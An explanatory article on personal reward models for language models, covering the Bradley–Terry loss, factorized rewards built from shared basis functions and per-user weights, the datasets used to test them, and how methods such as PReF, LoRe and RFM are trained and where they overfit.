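# Personal Reward Models Built from Shared Basis Functions and Per-User Weights

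## Reward models, pairwise comparisons and disagreement between users

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which is higher for responses that people would like more. AI developers use reward models to train chatbots and other language models. An ordinary reward model gives a response the same score for every user. In 2025, several research groups proposed personal reward models, which learn a few shared scoring functions from many people and describe each person by a short list of weights on those functions, much as a film recommender describes a viewer by a few tastes.

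### Learning a score from choices

The standard method is close to the one Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* to teach a language model to summarize Reddit posts. They gathered several summaries of each post, some written by people and some by models, and had hired labelers choose between two at a time. A comparison is one person's choice between two responses to the same prompt. They fitted a reward model to these comparisons, used it to score new summaries from the language model, and adjusted the language model to produce summaries that scored higher, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point. Without the penalty, the language model can produce text unlike anything the labelers judged, for which the scores mean little. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

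A reward model is a language model with a different last layer. A language model turns a prompt and response into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and its last layer normally uses that vector to predict the next word. In a reward model, the last layer turns the vector into a single score instead, usually using the embedding at the end of the text, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), one of the main papers on personal reward models, used embeddings of 4,096 numbers from an existing reward model and kept them fixed, so only the last layer was trained.

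People supply choices and the model supplies scores, so training needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. Then the probability that a person prefers y to another response y′ is

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If one response scores 2 and the other scores 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that the first response wins 73 times in 100. With a difference of 3 it would win 95 times in 100, and with no difference, 50. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also gives an older form of the rule, in which each response has a positive strength and its chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the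 two strengths. In this example the strengths are e² ≈ 7.4 and e¹ ≈ 2.7, and the first response's chance of winning is again 7.4 / (7.4 + 2.7) ≈ 0.73.

Only the difference matters. Scores of 102 and 101 would yield the same 73%, so a score of 102 means nothing by itself.

Training then looks for scores that make the actual choices probable. For each comparison, let z be the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The logistic loss is

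ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)),

which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person really made. In the example the loss is 0.31 if the person picks the response with the higher score and 1.31 if the person picks the other. The training program adds up the losses over all comparisons and changes the last layer (or the whole network) a little at a time to bring the total down. Each comparison pushes the two scores apart with a force equal to the probability that the model had given to the opposite outcome. An unexpected choice in the example pushes with force 0.73 and an expected one with 0.27.

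A reward model's raw scores have no absolute meaning, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging the model in other ways, including by its held-out accuracy. This is the share of comparisons not used in fitting for which the model gives the chosen response the higher score, and random guessing would achieve 50%.

### One score for people who disagree

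The logistic loss does not depend on who made each choice. This is a problem when people want different things, as they often do. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of someone who writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that speaks to their faith, while others would want a secular one. When the comparisons of both groups are pooled, they push each reply's score in opposite directions, so it settles somewhere between the scores that the two groups would produce separately.

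*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a question that has two possible answers, where 51% of the audience prefer the first and 49% the second. A system that cannot tell users apart can either always give the first answer, which leaves 49% of people unhappy every time, or give each answer as often as people prefer it, which leaves everybody unhappy about half the time. A shared reward model, fitted to everyone's comparisons with no personal part, would learn a score gap of log(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04, which is almost the same as it would learn from people who had no preference and chose at random.

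They also state the general principle as an inequality. Let q(u) be the probability that user u prefers the first answer, and let E stand for the average over users. If the system must pick an answer before it knows who is asking, the best it can do is to please a share max(E[q(u)], 1 − E[q(u)]) of users. If it picks afterwards, it can please E[max(q(u), 1 − q(u))]. And always

E[max(q(u), 1 − q(u))] ≥ max(E[q(u)], 1 − E[q(u)]).

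A system that knows the user can match users' choices at least as often as one that doesn't, because it can ignore that knowledge and pick the same answer for everyone. How much it gains depends on whether users disagree with each other or are each undecided. If 51% of users always prefer the first answer and 49% always prefer the second, knowing the user raises the match rate from 0.51 to 1. If every user instead picks the first answer 51% of the time, the pooled data look the same, but the match rate is 0.51 whether or not the system knows the user.

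So a lot hangs on whether the disagreement lies between people or within them. (The inequality also takes q(u) as known. In practice one has to estimate it from a few choices, and a bad estimate can do worse than the average. Barreto and colleagues' own theory implies that when users agree, a model that ignores their identity is often the better bet, because it needs fewer examples.)

A survey by Zhang and colleagues provides decent evidence that people differ in which responses they prefer. It covered 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four responses to everyday prompts. For most prompts, the researchers had prepared three of the four responses to differ along one of two dimensions of values: traditional versus secular, or economic and physical security versus self-expression. Most people were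 near the middle, but in every country a substantial number fell clearly into each of the four combinations of these values. Because the researchers chose those responses to bring out differences, the survey is a poor guide to how often people would disagree about a chatbot's ordinary responses.

There is also evidence that people disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days. They chose the same side 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response much better, but only 58.6% of the time, not far above chance, when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but Stiennon and colleagues found that two different labelers agreed on summaries 72% of the time, about as often as these participants agreed with their own strong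 preferences. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the results suggest that not all disagreement between users comes from differences in taste.

This inconsistency also limits the accuracy of any model, even a personal one. If a person picks a given side with probability p each time, their choices in the two sessions match with probability p² + (1 − p)². The match rate of 73.9% for strong choices then corresponds to a p of about 0.85, and the 58.6% for slight ones to about 0.71. Very roughly, a perfect model of these people would predict 85% of their strong choices and 71% of their slight ones.

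### One model for each person

One person does not make enough comparisons to train a separate reward model, which would otherwise be the obvious way to handle disagreement between users.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports that reward models of every size tested barely improved on chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Collecting four times as much data helped, but going over the same data four times did not. The exact threshold probably should not be taken too seriously, since *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) fits a smooth curve with no cliff. On that curve, performance grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, until it is constrained by the limit on how far the language model may drift. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues,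 2025) reports that a reward model trained on a single simulated user's answers needed over 500 comparisons to reach full performance.

Even 500 comparisons is far more than people give. In PRISM, one of the datasets described below, the median participant made 19 comparisons, and the task took 70 minutes on average, including a survey. At that pace, 500 comparisons would take about thirty hours. Training and storing a separate model for every user would also be expensive.

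A personal reward model therefore has to rely mostly on other people's comparisons, which are used to learn the shared scoring functions. Seen users are the people whose comparisons were used in that step. Unseen users arrive afterwards, and the system has to estimate their weights from the few comparisons they provide. Researchers usually report held-out accuracy separately for each group, since a method can do well on seen users and badly on unseen ones.

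### The datasets

Most of the evidence on these models comes from six datasets, three of which contain no human choices. If each person judged different pairs, it is also hard to tell differences between people from differences between the pairs.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers participants from 75 countries, who each held six conversations with language models, some about values or controversial subjects. Participants wrote their own prompts and rated up to four responses at a time on a scale from 1 to 100. Other researchers convert the ratings into comparisons in different ways. Bose and colleagues had fewer than four training examples per person, while Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, had a median of 15 pairs per person for testing alone. Shenfeld and colleagues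 needed many judges for each pair, which PRISM lacks, so their PRISM results describe simulated participants, played by the language model GPT-4o.

Stiennon and colleagues collected the summary comparisons in Reddit TL;DR. They trained their labelers to agree with the researchers and fired the lowest performers, so the comparisons probably reflect personal taste less than they otherwise would. Bose and colleagues kept the 40 labelers with at least 50 comparisons and reported an average of about 4,000 each. That implies about 160,000 comparisons in total, but the original paper reported 64,832, so the average may not be reliable.

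Zhang and colleagues collected the Community Alignment dataset from paid annotators in the same five countries as their survey, but the survey's 15,000 participants were a separate group. They had noticed that language models tend to produce responses with similar values, which gives people little to disagree about. So they prompted a model to write varied responses, and annotators chose one out of four.

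*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) has 10,402 prompts with eight responses each, and ten existing reward models scored every response. Each simulated user is a random weighting of those ten scores. Personal reward models assume exactly this form, so success on PersonalLLM is little evidence of whether real people's preferences have it.

For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 score four responses to each of 63,967 instructions for truthfulness, helpfulness and two other qualities. The dataset has no individual users, so Barreto and colleagues simulated them. They defined 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs, and had each simulated rater like or dislike each feature.

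Attributes is a synthetic dataset by Shenfeld and colleagues. They took seven pairs of opposite traits, such as verbose and concise or formal and informal, and told GPT-4o to judge responses as a user who prefers two of these traits. This gave them 84 simulated users. They showed GPT-4o each pair of responses in both orders, in case it favored whichever came first.

| Dataset | Who or what judged | Comparisons per judge | Did several judge the same pair? |
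| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM | 1,500 people | Median 19 | No |
| Reddit TL;DR | Hired labelers | About 4,000 for the 40 whom Bose and colleagues kept | Sometimes: 10–20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 people | Median 67 | Yes, at least 10 people on each of 2,582 prompts |
| PersonalLLM | Simulated users built from 10 reward models | Any number; Bose and colleagues used 45 per seen user and 9 per unseen user | Possible for every pair |
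| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | No separate users | No |
| Attributes | GPT-4o in 84 roles | 100 | Yes, all 84 on every pair |

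## Writing a personal reward as weights on shared basis functions

A personal reward model has one part that everybody shares and another, much smaller part for each person. The shared part consists of K basis reward functions, φ_1 to φ_K. Each takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number. The personal part is a list of K user weights, where w_uk is how much the k-th function counts for user u. The user's score for a response is the weighted sum

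r_u(x, y) = Σ_k w_uk φ_k(x, y).

This is the factorized reward. The name fits because each term multiplies a number that depends only on the user by a number that depends only on the text. To predict a choice, put the factorized reward into the Bradley–Terry model:

P(u prefers y to y′) = σ( Σ_k w_uk [φ_k(x, y) − φ_k(x, y′)] ).

Suppose there are two basis functions, one for concision and one for warmth. (Learned basis functions have no names and may not match anything a person would recognize.) Response A scores (2, 0) on concision and warmth, and response B scores (0, 1). Ana's weights are (1, 0.5), so A is worth 2 to Ana and B is worth 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and the model predicts that Ana prefers A with probability σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82. Ben's weights are (−0.5, 1), so A is worth −1 to Ben and B is worth 1. The difference is −2, and the predicted probability that Ben prefers A is σ(−2) ≈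 0.12.

The size of the weights matters as well as their proportions. Doubling Ana's weights to (2, 1) would not change which response Ana prefers in any pair, but would raise the probability of choosing A to σ(3) ≈ 0.95. Larger weights in the same proportions describe someone with the same tastes who chooses more consistently.

### The model as a matrix

Now add a pair of responses to another prompt: C, which scores (1, 2), and D, which scores (1, 0). They are equally concise, but C is warmer. Subtracting the scores within each pair gives (2, −1) for A against B and (0, 2) for C against D. Multiplying these by each person's weights and applying σ fills in a table of probabilities:

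| | Prefers A to B | Prefers C to D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Ben | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Ana and Ben disagree about A and B, but both would probably choose C over D.

With N users and M pairs of responses, the same calculation is

P = σ(WΦ).

Here W is an N × K matrix with one user's weights in each row, and Φ is a K × M matrix with one pair's score differences in each column. Shenfeld and colleagues write their model this way. The data form a matrix of the same shape as P. An entry is 1 if the user chose the first response of the pair and 0 if the user chose the second. Nearly all entries are blank because each person judges only a few pairs.

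The product WΦ has rank at most K, so every row is a mixture of the same K rows. For 1,000 users and 10,000 pairs, WΦ has ten million entries, but if K is 8, W and Φ contain only 88,000 numbers between them. This restriction makes it possible to estimate the missing entries from the observed ones.

The idea comes from research on recommender systems, where it is called collaborative ranking. Lu and Negahban (2014), in *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization*, and Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Completion*, studied users who compare items from a fixed list, such as films. Both papers assume that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the scores form a low-rank matrix with one row per user and one column per item. The intuition, according to Park and colleagues, is that each user judges items by a small set of features that all the items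 share. Others had built such models before, but Lu and Negahban gave the first theoretical guarantee for one. They proved that the number of comparisons needed to recover the scores is of the same order as the number of numerical ratings needed. This is a little surprising, because a comparison only shows which of two items a user likes more.

Park and colleagues calculated that, with N users and M items, each user has to supply roughly K(1 + M/N) comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is about 2K comparisons per user when there are as many items as users, and about 101K when there are a hundred times as many items as users.

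M does not work for a chatbot. A film gets its column of K numbers from people who have compared that film with others, but a chatbot's response is nearly always new, so nobody has compared it with anything and its column would be empty. Bose and colleagues calculate that a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces allows 32,000^2,048 possible texts of 2,048 pieces, a number with more than 9,000 digits.

Personal reward models therefore replace the list of columns with a neural network that computes a column from the text. If a new response resembles ones that people have already judged, the network should give it similar scores. The rest of the matrix, including the users' rows, works as before.

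### Computing the scores from text

The simplest choice for φ is a linear layer on top of frozen embeddings:

φ(x, y) = A e(x, y),

where e(x, y) is the embedding, D is its length (4,096 for Bose and colleagues, who used this version), and A is a K × D matrix that training has to find. A user's score is then (Aᵀw_u) · e(x, y), which has the same form as an ordinary reward model with its own last layer. The difference is that every user's last layer must be a mixture of the same K rows of A. If K is 8, A contains 32,768 numbers, and each further user adds 8 numbers instead of 4,096.

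Bose and colleagues also describe two more flexible options. One is to put a small neural network on the frozen embeddings, which can compute qualities that no weighted sum of the embedding's numbers would capture. The other is to also train the language model, which they suggest doing with LoRA, a technique that leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains small matrices added to its layers. Barreto and colleagues started from Gemma, a Google language model with about two billion parameters, replaced its last layer with a layer of K outputs, and trained it further.

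Frozen embeddings take little compute to use, but they only work if they retain the features people disagree about. Embeddings from a shared reward model may not retain them. If half of the model's training users liked formal language and half disliked it, training would have done little to make the embeddings encode formality.

Barreto and colleagues found some sign of this problem. When they refitted only the last layer of a trained shared reward model to ten comparisons from each new simulated user, the refitted model predicted the users' choices no better than the unchanged one. Their model, with 32 basis functions learned from data that recorded which user made each choice, predicted about 70% of choices from the same ten comparisons. They conclude that features learned without regard to who chose what cannot capture the differences between users. Another possible explanation is that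 the last layer has too many weights to fit from ten comparisons, whatever the embeddings contain.

Learned features for personal rewards first appeared in robotics. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) asked 15 licensed drivers to compare trajectories of a simulated car. Earlier work had scored such trajectories as a weighted sum of four hand-written features: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading, and avoiding collisions. Katz, Maleki and colleagues added a fifth feature, computed by a neural network, which improved the predictions for 14 of the 15 drivers by 2% to 21%. But they trained a separate network on each driver's 100 comparisons, so the drivers shared no learned feature.

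*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied this sharing to language models. One function common to all users turns a pretrained model's embedding into a shorter vector, and each user's reward is the dot product of that vector and a personal one, which is already the factorized reward. The paper is mostly theory, and its guarantees assume that people's true rewards have this form and that their personal vectors together cover every dimension.

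In the spring of 2025, three groups built working systems from the formula. Shenfeld and colleagues introduced PReF, Barreto and colleagues the reward-feature model (RFM), and Bose and colleagues low-rank reward modeling (LoRe). Barreto and colleagues regard all three as the same architecture with different emphases. Their paper focuses on how much data the model needs, PReF on how to train it reliably, and LoRe on comparisons with rival methods.

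### Disliking a quality

The three systems differ in which weights they allow. PReF and RFM accept any real numbers, including negative ones. LoRe requires a user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one, which is called the simplex constraint. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) uses the same constraint, but its main change is to treat a user's weights as uncertain instead of as exact values.

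Under the simplex constraint, a user can ignore a quality but cannot dislike it. In the example, the weights must be (w, 1 − w) for some w between 0 and 1. The difference between A and B is then 2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1, which is at least −1. The lowest possible probability of preferring A is therefore σ(−1) ≈ 0.27, for somebody who cares only about warmth, so the constrained model cannot produce Ben's 0.12.

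Ruling out negative weights makes sense if the designers choose the features and know whether people want more or less of each. Katz and colleagues did this after defining their four driving features so that higher values were better, since few people want more collisions. When the basis functions are learned in training, some people may prefer higher values of a given function while others prefer lower ones.

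Requiring the weights to sum to one has a further consequence. Since the last weight is one minus the others, the factorized reward becomes

r_u = φ_K + Σ_{k<K} w_uk (φ_k − φ_K).

Every user's reward includes φ_K in full, and the personal weights apply only to the K − 1 differences between the other basis functions and φ_K. With a single basis function there are no differences, so the model is a shared reward model.

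Eldagla and colleagues compared signed and simplex weights on synthetic users, using their own model for signed weights and LoRe's published code for simplex weights. They created 60 personas, each of which liked a few of ten concepts and disliked a few others, and had them all judge pairs from the same pool of 1,200 responses. The personas disagreed on 37% of the pairs. With one basis function, signed weights reached a held-out accuracy of 0.890, while simplex weights reached 0.509, about the same as guessing. With two basis functions, simplex weights reached 0.888.

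The reason is that two functions can be opposites. Call the single function v. With signed weights, each persona's reward is c·v, where c is positive for personas who like what v measures and negative for those who dislike it. With simplex weights on the two functions v and −v, the reward is

a·v + (1 − a)·(−v) = (2a − 1)·v.

For instance, a weight of a = 0.25 on v gives (2a − 1)·v = −0.5·v, so the persona dislikes what v measures. The factor 2a − 1 can only range from −1 to 1, but this doesn't really limit the size of the term, because training can make v as large as necessary.

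The same argument works for any K. Two points on a line can enclose any finite set of points on it if they are far enough apart, three points in a plane can do the same if their triangle is large enough, and K + 1 points are enough in K dimensions. A simplex model with K + 1 basis functions can therefore represent any group of users that a signed model can represent with K. If the functions are learned and K isn't tiny, needing one more function makes very little difference. The constraint also rules out many alternative sets of basis functions that would make identical predictions, which makes the functions somewhat easier to interpret.

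The synthetic test demonstrates the algebra well, but it isn't evidence of how often real people want opposite things, because the researchers gave the personas their dislikes. One function with signed weights predicted 89% of the choices, which suggests that most of the disagreement was along a single dimension, even though there were ten concepts. If the personas' tastes had been more varied, simplex weights would probably not have matched signed weights so closely with two functions.

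### Ideal points and encoders

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) uses the ideal-point model from psychology, in which each person has a favorite point in a space of possible responses and prefers whichever response is closer to it. Each user's ideal point is a weighted average of K prototype points, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1.

An ideal point seems the natural way to describe qualities that people want in moderation, such as length. But a factorized reward can do this too. Let L be a response's length and a the length that a user likes best, and let the user's score be minus the squared distance between them:

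−(L − a)² = −L² + 2aL − a².

The last term is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels. The remaining terms are a weighted sum of two basis functions, −L² and L. The weight on −L² is 1 for everyone, and the weight on L is 2a, which is personal. These two functions can express the reward for any ideal length.

PAL comes in two versions, and their relation to the factorized reward differs. In one, a neural network transforms both the response and the user's ideal point before the distance is measured. The network's output for a mixture of prototypes is generally not the same mixture of its outputs, so the score is not a weighted sum in the user's weights. The other version uses the angle between the response and an ideal point that depends on the prompt. If f(y) represents the response and g_k(x) is the k-th prototype for that prompt, the score is

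f(y) · Σ_k w_uk g_k(x) = Σ_k w_uk [f(y) · g_k(x)].

The term in square brackets is a basis reward function, so this version is a special case of Bose and colleagues' model, as they point out.

The other method, variational preference learning (VPL), comes from *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024). An encoder network maps some of a user's comparisons to a vector that describes the user. A second network computes a score from this vector and the embedding of a response. Because the second network is non-linear, VPL can represent users for whom the value of one quality depends on another.

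Barreto and colleagues give several reasons for preferring a weighted sum anyway. Fitting a new user's weights becomes ordinary logistic regression, which is reliable with little data. Developers can add their own functions, such as a safety score, to the learned ones. Methods also already exist for steering a language model by a weighted sum whose weights are supplied only when the system is in use.

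They also compared RFM with VPL, following VPL's test on UltraFeedback as closely as they could. RFM predicted 61.6% of choices correctly, and Poddar and colleagues had reported 61.5% for VPL. This is weak evidence about which method is better, because each of the test's four kinds of simulated user cared about only one quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. A weighted sum can describe such users, so VPL's extra flexibility wasn't needed.

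### What a weighted sum assumes

One assumption is that qualities contribute additively to the reward. Ana would always give up two units of warmth for one unit of concision, however warm or concise the response already is. But someone might enjoy a joke in a short reply and find the same joke tiresome in a long one. The model can still describe this person if one of its basis functions measures jokes in short replies, since φ can be any function of the text. However, the K basis functions will include this one only if it was needed to fit enough other people's comparisons.

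The other assumption is that a user's weights stay the same across prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues mention that one person might use a chatbot as a work assistant and another as a virtual friend. Many people presumably do both and want different things from it in each role.

Even though a user's weights do not depend on the prompt, the model can represent preferences that do, because the basis functions depend on the prompt. A single function could reward brevity in answers about code and patience in answers about grief, and one weight on it would be enough for each person who shares that pattern. The model needs more functions when people have different patterns. If Ana wants short answers at work and long ones at home, and Ben wants the reverse, the model needs one function for concision at work and another for concision at home. Five qualities and four kinds of prompt could require twenty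 basis functions instead of five, and every new user would then have to make enough comparisons to determine twenty weights.

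## Learning the basis functions and the weights together

Training a personal reward model means finding two sets of unknowns from the same comparisons: the shared functions φ_1 to φ_K, and a weight vector w_u for each seen user. The usual objective is the logistic loss again, with each user's factorized reward in place of the shared score:

L(W, φ) = Σ ℓ( Σ_k w_uk [φ_k(x, y) − φ_k(x, y′)] ).

The outer sum runs over all comparisons, where a user u chose y and rejected y′ in each. Minimizing L maximizes the joint probability the model assigns to all the users' choices, so this is a maximum-likelihood method.

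### Why the joint problem is hard

If the basis functions are fixed, finding the weights is easy. Each comparison then supplies K known numbers, so the model is ordinary logistic regression and the loss is convex in the weights. Convexity means that any local minimum is also a global minimum, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a worse one. If φ is a linear layer on frozen embeddings, the loss is also convex in the layer's parameters when the weights are fixed.

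The trouble comes from changing both at once. Take one user, one basis function and one pair of responses. Let w be the user's weight and d the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The loss is

L(w, d) = log(1 + e^(−wd)).

The loss is 0.02 at both w = 2, d = 2 and w = −2, d = −2, because the product wd is 4 in both cases. At the midpoint, w = 0, d = 0, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. A convex function could be at most 0.02 there, so the loss is not convex in w and d together.

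The slope at the midpoint, (0, 0), is zero in every direction, although the loss falls towards (2, 2) and rises towards (2, −2). Training that starts with very small numbers is therefore slow at first.

The two good points describe the same model with its signs flipped. In general, for any invertible K × K matrix R, replacing W with WR⁻¹ and Φ with RΦ leaves the product WΦ unchanged, so there are infinitely many equally good solutions. It doesn't matter which of them training reaches, but it may not reach any of them. If two basis functions start out identical and every user gives them equal weights, gradient descent changes both in the same way at every step. They stay identical, so the model can represent no more than one with K − 1 functions. Random starting values prevent exact ties, but the result still depends partly on which values are drawn.

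Shenfeld and colleagues describe a loss with many local minima, some with user weights that carry little information, and found that performance varied a lot between training runs. Eldagla and colleagues also found that the starting values alone moved validation accuracy by about 0.03 in either direction, while neighboring settings of the model's penalties changed it by only about 0.001.

Some of this variation may come from stopping too early. In a separate check, Eldagla and colleagues trained their model from ten different starting points and compared the learned reward direction for the whole population. The average cosine similarity between runs, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.82 after 1,500 steps and 0.9999 after 10,000. This is only weak evidence against Shenfeld and colleagues' account, because each user's direction in these fits was almost the same as the population's. The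 model was therefore close to a shared reward model with a linear layer, for which the problem is already convex.

### How PReF trains

PReF starts from the matrix of choices described earlier, C, which has a row for each user and a column for each pair. If the probabilities P = σ(WΦ) were known, one could apply the inverse of σ to every entry and factorize the result by standard methods. But the choices are only ones and zeros, and the inverse of σ is infinite at both. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore factorize C directly, as a noisy estimate of P, and use the result only as a starting point.

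The tool for this is the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a product C = USVᵀ. U has a row for each user, V has a row for each pair, and S is a diagonal matrix whose entries measure the importance of each component. Keeping the K largest components gives the closest matrix of rank K, in terms of squared error. PReF splits the importance evenly between users and pairs:

W = U S^(1/2), Φ = S^(1/2) Vᵀ.

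Suppose four users judge four pairs. Two of them choose the first response in pairs 1 and 2 and the second response in pairs 3 and 4, while the other two do the opposite. With K = 2, one valid decomposition gives the first two users weights of (1, 0) and the other two (0, 1). Pairs 1 and 2 get the column (1, 0), and pairs 3 and 4 get (0, 1). Multiplying the weights by the columns reproduces C exactly.

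The decomposition separates the two camps but does not yet predict their choices well. Its products are 1 where a user chose the first response and 0 where a user chose the second. Applying σ turns these into probabilities of 0.73 and 0.5, so the model gives even odds on half of the choices, even though the users were perfectly consistent. Further training on the logistic loss corrects this by making the zeros negative.

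Before that, PReF trains a neural network to predict the columns of Φ from text, using squared error. The network is built on a version of the language model Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters. PReF then adjusts the network and the users' weights together to reduce L. This last stage is short, with 500 steps of 32 comparisons each on Attributes and 1,000 steps of 64 on PRISM.

During this stage, PReF also adds an L2 penalty proportional to the sum of the squared user weights. Shenfeld and colleagues had noticed that either the weights or the basis functions tended to become very large, which made the model perform worse later. They trace this to the freedom to multiply one by any number and divide the other by the same number.

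A penalty on the weights alone does not remove that freedom. Halving all the weights and doubling all the basis functions leaves every prediction unchanged and cuts the penalty by three quarters, so shrinking the weights and enlarging the functions always lowers the penalty. The penalty probably still works in practice because the network starts at a sensible scale and can't move far from it in 500 or 1,000 steps. It also doesn't fix the directions of the K functions, since rotating the weight vectors does not change their lengths.

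Shenfeld and colleagues tested the two additions by training ten models on the same data with different random seeds, then repeating this without the L2 penalty or with random starting values instead of the decomposition. Random starting values made performance much more variable, especially for new users, and leaving out the penalty also increased the variability. This is good evidence that both additions make training more reliable, at least on the mostly simulated data that PReF uses. A developer with enough computing power could get some of the same benefit by training several models from random starts and keeping the one with the best validation accuracy.

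### Why several people must judge the same pairs

The decomposition relies on similarities between users' choices, so it needs users who have judged some of the same pairs. Without any overlap, it fails completely. If each pair has only one judge and blanks count as zeros, no two rows of C have a 1 in the same column, so each component corresponds to a single user. Keeping K components would then represent only the K users with the most ones and give everyone else weights of zero.

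Minimizing the logistic loss isn't enough to recover the matrix when each pair has only one recorded choice. One could give every user a weight of 1 and each pair a large score difference whose sign matches that choice. This fits the data perfectly with a single basis function, however much the users differ. Shenfeld and colleagues call the problem ill-posed for this reason.

PRISM lacks overlapping judgments, so Shenfeld and colleagues simulated its participants' choices, following the method of an earlier project called PERSONA. They kept 2,262 prompts that were likely to be controversial and took one response to each from PRISM. A language model then revised each response to suit a randomly chosen participant, which produced a second response that differed in some way people might care about. GPT-4o judged each pair in the roles of 50 participants. Its instructions included each participant's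 own account of their values, their demographic details and their ratings of qualities such as creativity and factuality.

This gave about 110,000 choices, or roughly 3% of the full matrix of 1,500 users and 2,262 pairs. On average, each simulated user judged about 75 pairs and had only two or three in common with any other user, but each overlapped with nearly all the others.

The simulated choices are probably easier to factorize than real ones. GPT-4o received the same kind of profile for each participant and may have based its choices on a few prominent facts in it. The researchers also chose the prompts and revised the responses to bring out disagreement. The Community Alignment dataset, which appeared later in 2025, would be a better test because it has real people judging the same pairs.

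Overlap in the pairs that users judge matters less when the basis functions are tied to the text from the start. With a linear layer on frozen embeddings, the model can't fit each pair's single recorded choice independently, because changing that pair's score differences also changes the scores of similar texts. The model can then learn whether two users agree even when they judged different pairs, if those pairs are similar. Eldagla and colleagues tested this by adding an artificial difference in taste to the embeddings of PRISM's real pairs, and their model recovered it. But this depends on how well the embeddings capture which pairs are similar.

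### The LoRe and RFM recipes

LoRe and RFM use no decomposition, so neither needs a matrix with overlapping judgments.

Bose and colleagues train only the linear layer A and the user weights. Their objective averages the loss within each user before adding up the users:

Σ_u (1/n_u) Σ ℓ( w_u · A[e(x, y) − e(x, y′)] ),

where n_u is the number of comparisons from user u and the weights obey the simplex constraint. Averaging means that somebody with ten comparisons has as much influence on the basis functions as somebody with a thousand. It stops the most active users from dominating, but it also gives each choice of the less active user a hundred times the influence, including the careless ones. In Bose and colleagues' own experiments this made little difference, since users within each dataset mostly had similar numbers of training comparisons.

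The published objective does not specify the order in which to update A and the weights. According to Eldagla and colleagues, the released code alternates between the two. This makes sense for a linear layer, since optimizing either one is a convex problem when the other is fixed. The joint problem is still not convex, so alternating can end in a poor solution.

LoRe also has few trainable parameters. With K = 8 and the 643 seen users in its PRISM experiment, it has about 38,000, compared with about 2.4 million for the version of VPL that Bose and colleagues tested. Eldagla and colleagues' model, also a linear layer on frozen embeddings, took about three minutes to train for 200 users on an ordinary processor, not counting the time to compute the embeddings.

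For RFM, by contrast, Barreto and colleagues trained all of Gemma's parameters along with the raters' weights, using plain gradient descent. Their learning rate, which sets the size of each step, was 0.00001, while Bose and colleagues used 0.5. Large steps are less risky in a single new layer than in a pretrained network, where they can destroy what the network has already learned.

The standard run had 6,000 steps with 32 comparisons in each, or about three passes over UltraFeedback. Each time a pair came up, the program picked one of the simulated raters at random and worked out which response that rater would prefer. A pair could therefore receive different answers on different passes, and the model could fit these differences only through the raters' weights. Barreto and colleagues set aside a tenth of the training data and used it to decide which version of the model to keep.

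They warn that if the network and K are too large, the model can turn into a set of separate reward models, one for each rater. It would then fit the raters' past choices very well, but its basis functions would describe those particular people and be of little use for anyone else. This warning applies to all three systems.

### Fitting the training data too well

A model overfits when it learns accidents of its training comparisons that do not carry over to new ones. Eldagla and colleagues found severe overfitting when they trained LoRe on 200 users from Community Alignment, after correcting a fault in how its released code prepared the data. They compared it with their own model, which adds penalties on the size of the rewards:

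| Model | Accuracy in training | Held-out accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LoRe | 0.995 | 0.61 |
| Eldagla and colleagues' model | 0.725 | 0.67 |
| Original reward model, without further training | – | 0.64 |

LoRe predicted nearly every choice that it had trained on, but did worse on new choices than the reward model that supplied its embeddings.

An accuracy of 0.995 is suspicious in itself. Even a perfect model of the people who judged the same pairs twice would predict only about 85% of their strong preferences. Community Alignment's annotators may have been more consistent, but hardly enough to make 99.5% possible. A model this accurate has almost certainly memorized some choices that its users would not repeat.

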